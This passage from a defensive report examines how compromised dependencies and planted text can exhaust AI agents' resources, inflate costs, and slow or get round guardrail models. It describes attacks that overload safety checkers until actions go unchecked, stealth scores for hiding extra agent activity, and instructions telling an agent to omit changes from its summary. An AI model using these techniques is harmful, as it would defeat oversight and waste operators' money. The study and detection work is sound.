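Changing the history also adds a cost, because the provider can no longer reuse the cached text after the change. Suppose a host compresses 50,000 tokens of history to 10,000. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the next call costs as much as 12,500 full-price tokens instead of 5,000, because the provider charges extra to cache the new version. Each later call saves the equivalent of 4,000 full-price tokens, so the compression pays for itself after two more calls. If cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price,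 it takes five more calls. A host that rewrote its history on every call could lose much of what it saved.

Compression also depends on choosing the right facts to keep. This was probably easier for Zhang and colleagues because they designed both the tasks and the rules that produced the summaries. With an unfamiliar tool, the host may not know which parts of a result the agent will need later, and a malicious tool can make its filler look like evidence.

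## How machines run out of resources and workflows stall

A compromised dependency can also stop an agent by using up resources the agent needs, such as memory, disk space or a free machine. The model may behave normally throughout. In the best-documented case, the attackers caused this by accident.

### The LiteLLM crash

On 24 March 2026, Callum McMahon of the software company FutureSearch was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, when his Mac began to freeze. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* traces the crash to the following steps:

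1. Cursor automatically started a tool server that FutureSearch had mostly stopped using.
2. A program called uvx downloaded the packages the server needed. These included LiteLLM, which McMahon hadn't chosen to install himself. Nobody had pinned it, meaning fixed the version to install, so uvx fetched the newest release. Attackers had uploaded that release, version 1.82.8, minutes earlier.
3. The release added a start-up file to Python's package folder. Python runs such files every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM.
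4. The start-up file launched a second Python process to steal credentials. As that process started, it ran the same file and launched a third, which launched a fourth.

The Mac's processor was fully loaded and about 11,000 processes were running. McMahon couldn't restart the computer normally and had to force it off. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), the machine had run out of memory. It had 48 GB, which 11,000 processes would fill if each used just over 4 MB. Operating systems limit how many processes a user can run, but McMahon had raised his limit to 16,000 for machine-learning work.

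FutureSearch's original warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), describes the growth in the number of processes as exponential. If each process launched only one more, the number would rise steadily instead, but nothing in the start-up file would stop the growth in either case.

FutureSearch and Snyk both consider the crash a bug in the malware. Version 1.82.7, which the attackers had released 13 minutes earlier, kept the malicious code in a part of LiteLLM that ran only when a program loaded it. By moving the code to a file that runs whenever Python starts, the attackers reached more machines but also created the runaway loop. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the theft would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this mistake.

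McMahon asked Claude Code to investigate, and it first attributed the suspicious command to itself because it often encodes commands in a similar way. After more questioning, it found the malicious package among uvx's stored downloads, and two minutes later it reproduced the attack in a container. FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, but Snyk puts the exposure at about three hours.

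Checking the downloaded files against their published fingerprints wouldn't have helped. The attackers had stolen LiteLLM's publishing token, so the registry listed their files as genuine. They got the token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process also downloaded without a pinned version.

FutureSearch stresses that the attack involved no prompt injection, because its code ran when the tool server started. Any agent working on the Mac would have stopped along with everything else.

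### Packages sabotaged on purpose

In January 2022, Marak Squires protested by sabotaging two popular JavaScript packages he maintained, colors and faker, which disabled software that depended on them. GitHub Advisory Database's *Infinite loop causing Denial of Service in colors* (2022) lists three versions of colors with an infinite loop that printed random characters and consumed resources without limit.

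Accounts differ on how the npm package faker was sabotaged. CNCF TAG Security's *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer* describes infinite loops in both packages. Sonatype's *npm libraries colors and faker sabotaged in protest by their maintainer* reports a loop only in colors and identifies the line that contained it. Squires, the maintainer, had instead removed faker's working code.

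More than 19,000 projects depended on colors, according to Sonatype. The sabotage disrupted large projects such as Jest, a testing tool, and aws-cdk, which developers use to set up Amazon cloud services. If a coding agent had run an affected program, the command would never have finished and would have printed meaningless output endlessly. The agent's host would have needed a limit on time or output to recover.

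*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes a later group of nine packages that used a much less obvious method. The packages were on NuGet, the main registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. They did what they advertised, but also contained about 20 malicious lines among thousands of useful ones. After a set date in August 2027 or November 2028, most would give a program about a 20% chance of shutting down each time it used its database.

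One package, Sharp7Extend, targeted programs that control industrial machinery and could shut them down as soon as it was installed. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also made about 80% of certain commands fail while reporting that they had succeeded. The nine packages were downloaded 9,488 times in total, but Pandya names no victim. They were still available when he published, and SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that they were later removed.

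If each operation has a 20% chance of ending the program, the program has a $0.8^n$ chance of completing *n* operations. A test that used the database ten times would therefore pass only about 11% of the time. An agent that reran the test until it passed would need about nine attempts on average, and it might rewrite working code while looking for the fault. None of the packages targeted agents, but random failures like these could delay one for a long time.

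### Agents that keep too much

Agents can also run out of memory or disk space because their own software never frees it. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines 20 open-source agents that run as web services for such flaws. In the study, the attacker is a remote user who sends requests, and the agent's software and dependencies are trustworthy.

The researchers identified 2,025 places where the agents stored data and might be vulnerable, and sorted them by when the agent freed the space:

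| When the agent frees the space | Share of places | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| After each request | 77.3% | Use up everything with one request |
| At the end of the session | 14.1% | Keep adding data in one session |
| Never | 8.6% | Return as often as needed |

They then built AgentDoS, a program that tests these places automatically. It uses a language model to write plausible requests, measures how much memory and disk space each one uses, and refines the ones that use the most. If the agent stops responding, AgentDoS reports a flaw.

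It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of the flaws now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. One agent cut off each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 MB, but it never deleted the files, so 34 downloads would be enough to fill a 10 GB disk.

Another agent kept a record of the conversation in memory without sending it back to the model, so the model's context window didn't limit the record's size.

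The test conditions made it fairly easy to exhaust an agent's resources. Each agent had only the minimum resources its developers specified, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if they specified none, and the researchers' test files included web pages of about 30 GB. A larger server would take longer to run out of resources, but an agent that never deletes anything would still eventually fill its disk and fail.

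AgentDoS may also have missed many flaws. Luo and colleagues report that it found 94.7% of the flaws in their benchmark, but the benchmark contained only the flaws AgentDoS had found and two others. The researchers found those two by checking a random 5% of the places AgentDoS hadn't flagged. At that rate, the unchecked 95% would contain nearly 40 more, about as many as AgentDoS found, but two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

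The study didn't test compromised dependencies, but they could exploit some of the same flaws. A package running on the agent's machine has little need to, because it can fill the disk itself. A remote tool server can't write to the disk directly, but it could return huge results or links to huge files for the agent to store.

An agent writing a literature review may need dozens of papers at once, so developers can't delete everything after each step. AutoGPT, which had seven of the flaws, now limits each download to 100 MB and each run's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends.

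### Overloading the model that checks the agent

Some hosts use a language model, called a guardrail, to decide whether to allow each action. The guardrail reads the proposed action and much of what the agent has seen. The agent has to wait for the decision, so a slow guardrail delays every step.

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked guardrails by planting text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a project's README. The attacker controls no tool and doesn't need access to the agent. The text resembles the guardrail's method of analysis, so the guardrail treats it as part of the check and reasons for much longer than necessary.

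The researchers developed the text on one openly available guardrail model, then tested it on that model and seven others. The text made the models' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long. The researchers also tried six earlier attacks on one of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none lengthened its reasoning by more than 20%. Those attacks mostly distract a model with an unrelated puzzle, which a guardrail tends to treat as something to inspect. Two of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are now old, so current guardrails may respond differently.

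In the most extreme case, a check in a test with several cooperating agents took 730.8 seconds, 148 times as long as normal. Checks took eight times as long on average when the planted text arrived in messages between agents, and about ten times as long when it arrived in tool output.

The delay also spread to agents that hadn't read the text. Four worker agents shared one guardrail, which handled their requests one at a time. While it spent more than 12 minutes on the affected worker, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work in the same time.

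The README was the most effective place to put the text for coding agents. The guardrail in OpenHands produced 25.9 times as many reasoning tokens on average. Zhou, Wang and colleagues conclude that a task's safety checks would take over 59 minutes instead of 138 seconds. That figure appears to be a projection that assumes 15 actions and a delay proportional to the number of tokens, rather than a measured time.

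A dependency could deliver the same text through its documentation or, like NVIDIA's library, by writing a file into the project. The researchers tested neither route, but the guardrail would process the text the same way wherever it came from.

A time limit stops the guardrail from reasoning forever, but the host still has to decide what to do without an answer. The researchers compared the options on ten online shopping tasks:

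| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 0 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then allow the action | 6 | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then block the action | 3 | 34 |

When the host allowed unchecked actions, the agent entered payment details and placed an order without a completed safety review. When the host blocked unchecked actions, it stopped 34 of 55 actions. The difference between five and six completed tasks means little with only ten tasks. The unchecked payment is more worrying because it shows how an attack meant to slow an agent can also remove a safeguard.

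### When extra tokens slow other users

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that long outputs often don't slow down everyone who shares a model server. In their study, the attacker is another customer of the same server who sends requests designed to produce very long replies.

The researchers used vLLM, a popular program for running models, on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. Even when 50% to 75% of requests came from the attacker, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of a reply, and each later token took about 7% longer.

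The server limits the damage through continuous batching. At each step it generates the next token for every active request, and it admits a waiting request as soon as another finishes. A long reply occupies one place in the batch, but short requests can still use the others. Older systems processed requests in fixed groups, so every request in a group had to wait for the longest reply to finish.

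The requests still share the GPU's memory. To produce each token, the server reads the contents of the key-value cache for every active request. Wang and colleagues approximate the time per step as

$$T \approx \frac{aF}{B} + b$$

where *F* is the number of tokens in the cache, *a* is the amount of memory each occupies, *B* is the speed at which the GPU reads memory, and *b* is the time for work that doesn't depend on the cache. More cached text therefore slows every user a little. Once the cache is full, new requests have to wait, and the server may suspend active ones and later repeat some of their work.

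The researchers designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze to cause this. It first fills the cache with long replies, then adds smaller requests to keep the server at its limit. They compared it with three earlier long-output attacks, measuring how many seconds ordinary users waited on average for the first token:

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain text |
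|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

Engorgio had almost no effect on this wait, but LoopLLM and ExtendAttack made it several times as long or more. The finding that long outputs barely affect other users therefore holds only while the server has spare memory. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack even caused a longer wait than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze. The researchers ran vLLM with its default settings on their own machines, and a commercial service with per-customer limits or a different queueing policy might resist these attacks better.

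Anyone who claims that more tokens cause delay therefore needs to specify who is delayed. Long replies delay the victim's own agent because the model produces output one token at a time. Wang and colleagues measured 35 milliseconds per token for Qwen without an attack. At that rate, 10,000 extra output tokens would take almost six minutes. Extra input usually adds less time because the model can process many input tokens at once. In one Clawdrain run, input rose almost ninefold but the task took only 56 seconds longer.

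Other users should notice little unless the server is nearly full. They are more likely to be affected on a company's own server than at a large provider, where Luo and colleagues expect resource controls to protect other customers. In the exchange-rate experiment, the attack roughly halved other users' speed without filling the cache, probably because the server had to read far more cached text at each step.

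### One slow job and the jobs behind it

A slow step can also delay unrelated work waiting in the same queue. Many teams have a machine, often called a runner, that tests each proposed code change. Suppose a team has one runner and submits an average of four jobs an hour, at random times.

The simplest model of such a queue is known as M/M/1. It assumes one machine, random arrivals, and job lengths that vary widely around an average. If *A* is the average time between arrivals and *S* is the average job length, the average wait before a job starts is

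$$W = \frac{S^2}{A - S}$$

With four jobs an hour, *A* is 15 minutes. Jobs that average 10 minutes wait for 100 ÷ 5 = 20 minutes. The wait rises much faster than the job length:

| Average job length | Share of time the runner is busy | Average wait before starting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 67% | 20 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 73% | 30 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 13 minutes | 87% | 85 minutes |
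| 14 minutes | 93% | 196 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 100% | No stable average |

Adding three minutes to a ten-minute job more than quadruples the wait. A runner with plenty of spare time can catch up after a few long jobs, but one that is busy 87% of the time recovers so slowly that more jobs usually arrive before it catches up.

When four jobs arrive an hour and each takes 15 minutes, the runner has no spare capacity, so the queue has no stable length. The five-minute sleep from NVIDIA's demonstration would lengthen a ten-minute job to 15 minutes if each test started the program once. At 16 minutes per job, the runner would finish only 3.75 jobs an hour, and the backlog would grow by six jobs a day.

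Real queues differ from the model. If every job took the same time, the average waits would be half as long: 10 minutes for ten-minute jobs and 42 minutes for thirteen-minute ones. If a team submits jobs only during the day, its runner can also work through the backlog overnight. The 15-minute limit still applies whenever jobs keep arriving at this rate for a long period.

An agent may sit idle between two model calls while it waits for a test result. It uses no tokens during that time, so its bill may look normal, but it would join the queue five times for a task with five rounds of testing. The total wait would average 100 minutes with ten-minute tests and about seven hours with thirteen-minute tests.

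### Timeouts and retries

A tool server that accepts a request and never replies can stall an agent indefinitely unless a timeout ends the wait after a set period. But the timeout only produces an error, which the host or the model then has to handle, often by trying again.

Retrying makes sense after a brief network fault, but it adds work when the system is already overloaded. If a third of attempts fail and the caller retries until one succeeds, a job needs 1.5 attempts on average, by the same formula as for the rounds in Work Loop. If the team's ten-minute tests fail near the end, each job takes about 15 minutes of work on average, which is enough to saturate the runner. A dependency could therefore stall the queue by crashing one test in three, without slowing any individual test.

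Several parts of a system may also retry independently. Suppose a tool server makes up to four attempts to reach an outside service, the host calls the tool up to four times, and the pipeline runs the whole job up to four times. A service that is down could receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests for one piece of work. The model may add more requests by calling the tool again with slightly different inputs, and each new decision requires another model call that includes the retained history.

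Timeouts can make a backlog worse if the clock starts when a job joins the queue. Suppose the team's system resubmits any job that hasn't finished within an hour. In the M/M/1 model, about 14% of jobs exceed an hour when the average job takes 10 minutes, and about 54% when it takes 13. If the original jobs stay in the queue, resubmitting that 54% once would raise arrivals from four an hour to more than six, but the runner can finish only 4.6 an hour.

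The extra jobs make the queue longer, so more jobs time out and the system resubmits them too. By then, removing the dependency that caused the delay may not be enough, because healthy jobs would still wait behind duplicates of older ones, and some would time out before they started. Somebody may have to clear the queue by hand.

### Shared quotas

Agents that run on separate machines can still affect one another through a shared account. Providers often limit how many tokens or requests an account can use per minute, and companies may set a daily or monthly budget for a whole team.

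Suppose ten agents share a limit of one million input tokens a minute. Each makes four calls a minute with 20,000 input tokens per call, so together they use 800,000 tokens a minute. A malicious tool then fills one agent's history until each of its calls carries 180,000 tokens. That agent now needs 720,000 tokens a minute, and the total rises to 1.44 million. If the provider counts all of this input towards the limit, it will start rejecting requests from all ten agents, including those that have never used the tool. Their hosts may then retry, adding more requests.

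A work loop that adds model calls without enlarging them may hardly change an agent's usage per minute, because the agent usually waits for one reply before requesting the next. But the loop can run for hours and use up the account's daily or monthly budget. Other agents on the account could then fail long after the loop began, with little to connect their failures to it.

The agent that reaches a resource limit may not be the one that used most of the allowance. Luo and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by consuming nearly all of a resource and then stopping. When the next honest user makes an ordinary request, the system fails, and its operators are likely to investigate that user first.

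## How the effects are measured and detected

An operator who watches only the monthly bill will miss an attack that adds delay, and one who watches only the clock may miss an attack that adds tokens. A useful record of each run covers elapsed time, model calls, tool calls, retries, input tokens, output tokens, cost, and whether the agent completed the task. Different attacks change different parts of it:

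| Attack | What rises | What may look normal |
|---|---|---|
| A sleep added to the program the agent is testing | Elapsed time | Model calls, tokens |
| A tool that withholds its answer | Tool calls, tokens, cost | The final answer |
| A tool that returns one huge result early on | Input tokens on every later call | Number of calls, the final answer |
| A model trained to reason for too long | Output tokens, time per model call | Number of calls, the final answer |
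| A package that crashes one test in three | Retries, elapsed time | The length of each successful test |

Total time and token counts can hide the cause of a change. If the host records both for each call, the operator can see whether one tool became slower or every input became larger. Cached and uncached input need separate entries because their prices differ so much. The record should also include the versions of the model, host and dependencies, along with copies of the instruction files and tool descriptions. Copies of the tool descriptions are needed because a remote server can change them at any time.

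Measurements should include failed runs. In the Clawdrain tests, Dong, Lu and colleagues kept runs that failed, timed out or had their history shortened. Without them, the results would have omitted Claude's costly failure at the most demanding setting. A simple way to account for failures is to divide the cost of all runs by the number of completed tasks. If ten runs cost $2 in total and five fail, the average cost is 20 cents per run but 40 cents per completed task.

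Token counts may be incomplete. In *Token Budgets*, a study of runaway agent costs, Khan (2026) warns that a reply cancelled partway may arrive without its usage figures. The host's total would then be too low, so operators should check it against the provider's bill.

### Correct answers and misleading ratios

A correct final answer doesn't rule out any of the attacks in the table. Kimi K2.6 passed as many checks under the Work Loop attack as it did normally, but used 36 times as many tokens. A wrong answer isn't good evidence of an attack either, since agents often fail ordinary tasks.

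Ratios can also be misleading. In the four-call test, Zhang and colleagues found that attacked sessions cost at most 31% more than ordinary sessions, but between 16 and 37 times as much as sending a session's first input once. The second ratio is large mainly because a session contains several calls. The team's input Cost Amplification Factor has the same weakness.

Anyone reporting an amplification factor needs to describe the baseline, including the task, the model, the number of runs, and whether the figure is an average, a median or a single result. Gemini's two Clawdrain factors, a median-based 16.40 and a single-run 8.89, show how much these details matter. For most purposes, the best baseline is the same task on the same model with a trusted version of the dependency.

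### A score for how well an attack hides

Dong, Lu and colleagues argue that a correct answer isn't enough to make an attack stealthy, because the user may see the extra work on the way to it. Their stealth score starts at 1 for a correct answer and falls as the attack adds visible activity:

$$S_i = \frac{C}{1 + \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\Delta_k}$$

*C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The sum covers four kinds of activity: model calls, calls to the malicious skill's checking script, rejected attempts that the agent has to repeat, and elapsed time. For each kind, the excess is

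$$\Delta_k = \frac{\max(0,\; x_k - x_k^0)}{\max(1,\; x_k^0)}$$

where $x_k$ is the amount in the attacked run and $x_k^0$ is the amount in a matching normal run. The weight $w_{i,k}$ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how clearly interface *i* shows that kind of activity.

Consider a task that normally takes four model calls and 30 seconds. Under attack, it takes eight model calls, three script calls, one repeated attempt and 60 seconds. The excesses are 1, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. With some plausible weights, the score depends heavily on the interface:

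| Interface | What the user can see | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window with full details | All four kinds of activity | 1 ÷ 7 = 0.14 |
| Terminal with brief progress messages | Only the longer wait | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Scheduled run with no display | Nothing at the time | 1.00 |

Dong, Lu and colleagues also concluded that what a user sees depends on the interface. A chat window may show each repeated call and the long list of numbers in it, while a terminal can replace them with a friendly progress message. In a scheduled run, the calls may go unnoticed until someone reads the logs or the bill.

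However, they didn't measure the weights or test whether people notice the activity. They set every weight to 1 in their published scores. A DeepSeek run with six extra model calls and 24 extra seconds scored 0.181, and a Gemini run with nine extra calls and 56 extra seconds scored 0.081. The two runs used different versions of the attack, so the scores don't show which model makes the activity easier to hide.

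The score also leaves out token use, because Dong, Lu and colleagues treat it as a measure of the attack's strength. A scheduled run could therefore score 1 however many tokens it used. A wrong answer always scores 0, even if the agent works overnight and nobody checks its answers for a week.

### Comparing two versions of a dependency

An operator who suspects a new release can run the same tasks with the old version and the new one:

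1. Choose tasks that use the dependency and have answers a program can check.
2. Prepare two environments that differ only in the version of that dependency. Fix the versions of everything else, including the model where the provider allows it.
3. Start every run from a fresh copy, with dummy credentials. Otherwise, an instruction file planted in one run could affect the next.
4. Run each task with both versions, in random order and over the same period.
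5. Compare the full records, including those of failed runs.

Agents vary so much from run to run that a small delay is hard to find. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation. If run times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 seconds, about two-thirds of runs finish within 12 seconds of the average. The number of runs needed with each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

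where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the delay the operator wants to find. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the delay if it is real.

For a five-second delay, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 144 ÷ 25 = 90.4, so the operator needs about 91 runs per version. The number changes with the square of the delay:

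| Delay | Runs needed with each version |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,261 |
| 2 seconds | 566 |
| 5 seconds | 91 |
| 10 seconds | 23 |
| 30 seconds | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 1 |

A five-minute delay is 25 times the standard deviation of run times, so an operator who already knows that figure can detect the delay with one run with each version. At ten cents a run, detecting a five-second delay would cost about $18, and a one-second delay about $452.

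Better measurements can reduce these numbers. Part of the 12 seconds may come from differences between tasks, which cancel out when the operator compares both versions on each task. If repeated runs of the same task vary by only six seconds, running 23 tasks once with each version is enough to find a five-second delay. Timing individual steps helps even more, because a five-second delay stands out almost immediately in a tool call that normally varies by half a second, even if the length of the whole run is very unpredictable.

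Token counts need more care because they rarely follow a bell curve. One runaway session can dominate an average, as happened with GLM-4.6 in the Qwen-Code tests. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with a rank-based test, which depends on how often an attacked run uses more tokens than an ordinary one. With GPT-4o mini, each of the five runs of one attack used more tokens than any of the five ordinary runs. The difference was statistically significant even after the researchers adjusted for testing six models.

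Such adjustments matter because testing many measures from a full record makes a chance finding more likely. Eight independent measures, each tested at 5%, would produce at least one false finding about a third of the time. In practice the measures tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the risk, but choosing the main measure before looking at the results is still safer.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that the new version is safe. If an attack appears in only 1% of runs, there is a 40% chance that 91 runs will miss it. The test environment may also keep the attack from starting. NVIDIA's library did nothing unless it found an environment variable indicating that it was running in Codex, so a test on an ordinary laptop would have looked normal.

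### Filters and safety judges

Some detectors look for an attack while the agent is working. Zhou and colleagues tested several on their tool that withholds its answer, and none detected the attack.

The researchers started with a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. Garbled attack text tends to score high and fluent prose low. For each run, they scored the user's query and the tool's first reply and kept the higher value. They set the threshold at the highest score among the honest tools' descriptions, so that the filter wouldn't reject any of them.

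Perplexity is a poor way to recognise the attack text, which is ordinary English. Its perplexity was about 11 to 15, depending on the scoring model, while the thresholds for rejecting text ranged from 39 to 94. A lower threshold might catch the attack, but it would also reject any legitimate text that scored higher.

The researchers then asked the model whether it should abort suspicious behaviour, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, judge the whole run. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, but often flagged OverThink, the attack that distracts a model with an unrelated puzzle.

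This difference makes sense because the safety models were classifying runs as safe or unsafe. A list of numbers contains nothing dangerous, and the tool presents it as a required step. A judge that checked whether each step was necessary might do better, but it would need information about how the tool normally works. Zhou and colleagues recommend detectors that compare an agent's behaviour with a normal baseline, though they didn't build one.

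Scanning a skill before installation has a similar limit. The scanners tested on malicious skills caught most of those that contained harmful code but none of the original ones written only in prose.

### An alarm for growing inputs

Zhang and colleagues had more success with an alarm that ignores the meaning of the text and measures how quickly the input grows. At its middle setting, the alarm goes off if

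$$\Delta p > 10{,}000 \quad \text{or} \quad \left(\Delta p > 2{,}000 \;\text{ and }\; \frac{\Delta p}{p_1} > 3\right)$$

where $\Delta p$ is the increase in input tokens from one model call to the next and $p_1$ is the size of the first input. The first condition catches a very large addition. The second catches a smaller one that is large for that session, and its minimum of 2,000 tokens prevents false alarms over trivial amounts.

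The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks that each lasted several turns. With the alarm and three other limits active, the alarm responded first in 40 of them. On a set of six attacks, it went off after an average of about 4% of the attack's total cost. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens also stopped all six, but only after 26% of the cost. That ceiling would be useless for many coding agents because they often start with about 19,000 tokens.

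False alarms were also rare. The team ran 210 ordinary scenarios on each of five combinations of provider and model, and the alarm went off in 2 of the 1,050 runs, or 0.19%. Both of those runs began with unusually small inputs. Treating every first input as at least 768 tokens removed both false alarms but slightly delayed detection. The researchers chose that correction after seeing the results.

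At 1,000 similar runs a day, a company would get about two false alarms. If only one run in 10,000 were under attack, about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false, even if every attack set off an alarm. Operators would therefore need a quick way to check each alarm.

The false alarm rate could be quite different for coding agents. The ordinary runs averaged only about three turns, and 3 of the 2,292 turns that followed a run's first turn crossed the threshold. At the same rate per turn, a 100-turn session would have about a 12% chance of a false alarm. Coding agents rarely start with tiny inputs, so they should avoid the problem behind these two cases. But an agent that reads a large source file could easily add more than 10,000 tokens at once.

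An attacker who knows the growth alarm's threshold can stay below it. The researchers constructed a sequence in which each call added 9,999 tokens. The alarm did not go off, but a separate limit on input size stopped the session at the third turn, after it had cost about ten cents.

Without that separate limit, growth just under the threshold could greatly increase token use. An agent that started with 19,000 tokens and gained 9,999 on each call would nearly fill a 200,000-token window by its nineteenth call. By then it would have used about 2.07 million input tokens in total, compared with 532,000 if each result had added 1,000. The alarm also can't detect a sleep, which adds no tokens, or a work loop that adds many short rounds.

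### Accidents that look like attacks

Agents can run up large bills without any attacker. Khan searched the public issue reports of 21 open-source agent projects and kept 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026, 63 of which the study counts as confirmed overruns. Most of the rest are requests for a spending limit or maintainers' acknowledgements that their software lacked a working one. Khan grouped all 110 by cause:

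| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Loops that keep retrying | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost reports | 22 |
| Growing model input | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No overall spending limit | 12 |
| Several agents drawing on one budget | 11 |
| Settings that never reached the provider | 6 |
| Costly images or other media | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second person who sorted the entries independently often chose a different cause. Agreement was moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some categories describe why nobody noticed or stopped the spending rather than what caused it.

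Individual cases closely resemble the attacks. One Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days on a loop in which the agent kept shortening its history. A user of a different product reported losing about $2,150. In Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, the component that monitored the agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. An operator investigating that bill would have needed to check the monitoring as well as the agent.

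Khan looked specifically for reports of overruns, so the catalogue can't show how common they are. In a smaller check of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related search terms, 12 had relevant reports. Accidental overruns are well documented, but none of the real supply-chain attacks described earlier was designed to run up an agent's bill. Without evidence to the contrary, an unexplained loop is therefore more likely to be a fault than an attack.

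Several other things can also look like the effect of a new dependency:

- The provider may update the model, which can change how many steps it takes. Khan also warns about changes to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because the same text may then produce a different count.
- A busy provider may reply slowly or reject requests, which leads to retries. Some of Zhang and colleagues' measurements of spending per minute included such delays.
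- An earlier run can leave text in the cache and make the next one cheaper. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents with a ten-cent limit completed 4 of 12 tasks when those runs came first and 9 of 12 when they came second.
- Random variation can be enormous. In 11 runs of one attack on Llama, the standard deviation of the amplification was about three times the average. With that much variation, the earlier formula gives roughly 150 runs per version just to find a doubling.

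Running both versions in random order over the same period deals with the first three fairly well because the changes affect both versions about equally. Only more runs or better measurements help with the fourth.

Resource use alone can't show whether a dependency is malicious, because a careless loop and a deliberate one may produce identical records. Signs of concealment are more useful. Code that switches itself off when someone starts a debugger is unlikely to be accidental, as are instructions telling the agent to leave a change out of its summary. Other warning signs include instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose, a published package that doesn't match its source code, and a release that the maintainers don't recognise.

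A fault and an attack can also occur together. A crash that the attackers apparently hadn't intended exposed LiteLLM's malicious release. Finding an ordinary bug behind a slowdown therefore doesn't rule out an attack.

### Tracing the cause

When the evidence points to a dependency, an investigator can start by comparing the records of the last normal run and the first abnormal one to see which packages, skills, tool descriptions and model versions changed. The comparison has to include indirect dependencies, which the project's developers may never have heard of.

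Instruction files such as AGENTS.md need a separate check because the project's version history can miss a file that Git is set to ignore, or one that existed only inside a temporary container. The host can avoid this gap by saving a copy of these files at the start and end of each run. If AGENTS.md changed during a run and nobody asked for the change, the investigator has a likely cause and an approximate time.

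Process records can then show which program wrote the file. In NVIDIA's demonstration, they would identify the small Go program that wrote AGENTS.md and the command that started the program. Since the program did not need to write instructions for an agent, the investigator would know to examine its code and the library it imports.

The conversation record helps when the hostile text came from a tool. The investigator finds the first model call that led to an unnecessary action and reads what the host had added to the input since the previous call. If nothing there explains the action, the investigator compares the reply the host received with the provider's own copy, if one exists. A difference would point to a router or another service between the host and the provider.

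The final test is to undo the suspected change and see whether the problem disappears. If many packages changed at once, the investigator can restore half of them, run the tasks again, and continue with whichever half contains the fault. With 64 changed packages and one at fault, this takes six rounds. Each round needs only a run or two to detect a five-minute delay, but could need dozens to detect a five-second delay.

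Every round should start from a clean copy of the project. Otherwise, an instruction file or edit left over from an earlier round could keep the problem going and lead the investigator to wrongly rule out the compromised package.

### Half a second in xz

In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used set of data-compression tools. This is the best-known example of finding a compromised dependency through its use of resources, though it did not involve an AI agent. *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) reports that one of the project's maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, had added the backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It targeted OpenSSH, the program that many servers use for remote logins.

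Freund, posting as andresfreund (2024), explains in *A backdoor in xz* that he was running small speed tests and wanted as little other activity on the computer as possible. He noticed that the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on attempts that failed immediately because the username was wrong. He then profiled the program, measuring where it spent its time. Writers often describe the discovery as the result of a slow login, which isn't quite accurate.

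In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the compromised version was installed and 0.807 seconds after. The client program used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both tests because the extra work took place on the server, so measuring only the client's processor time would not have revealed the delay.

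Each time the login program started, the backdoor searched the computer's memory for the function it was designed to replace, and the slowdown was a side effect of this search. Freund recorded the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the two recordings diverged, and used a debugger to examine the code just before that point.

The backdoor made this kind of comparison difficult because it ran only under certain conditions. It stayed inactive if the login program started with a setting normally present in a terminal window. On one of Freund's older machines, the same command took about 0.5 seconds without that setting and 0.01 seconds with it, so a developer who tried to reproduce the slowdown by hand could easily have seen the fast result. The backdoor also detected some debugging tools.

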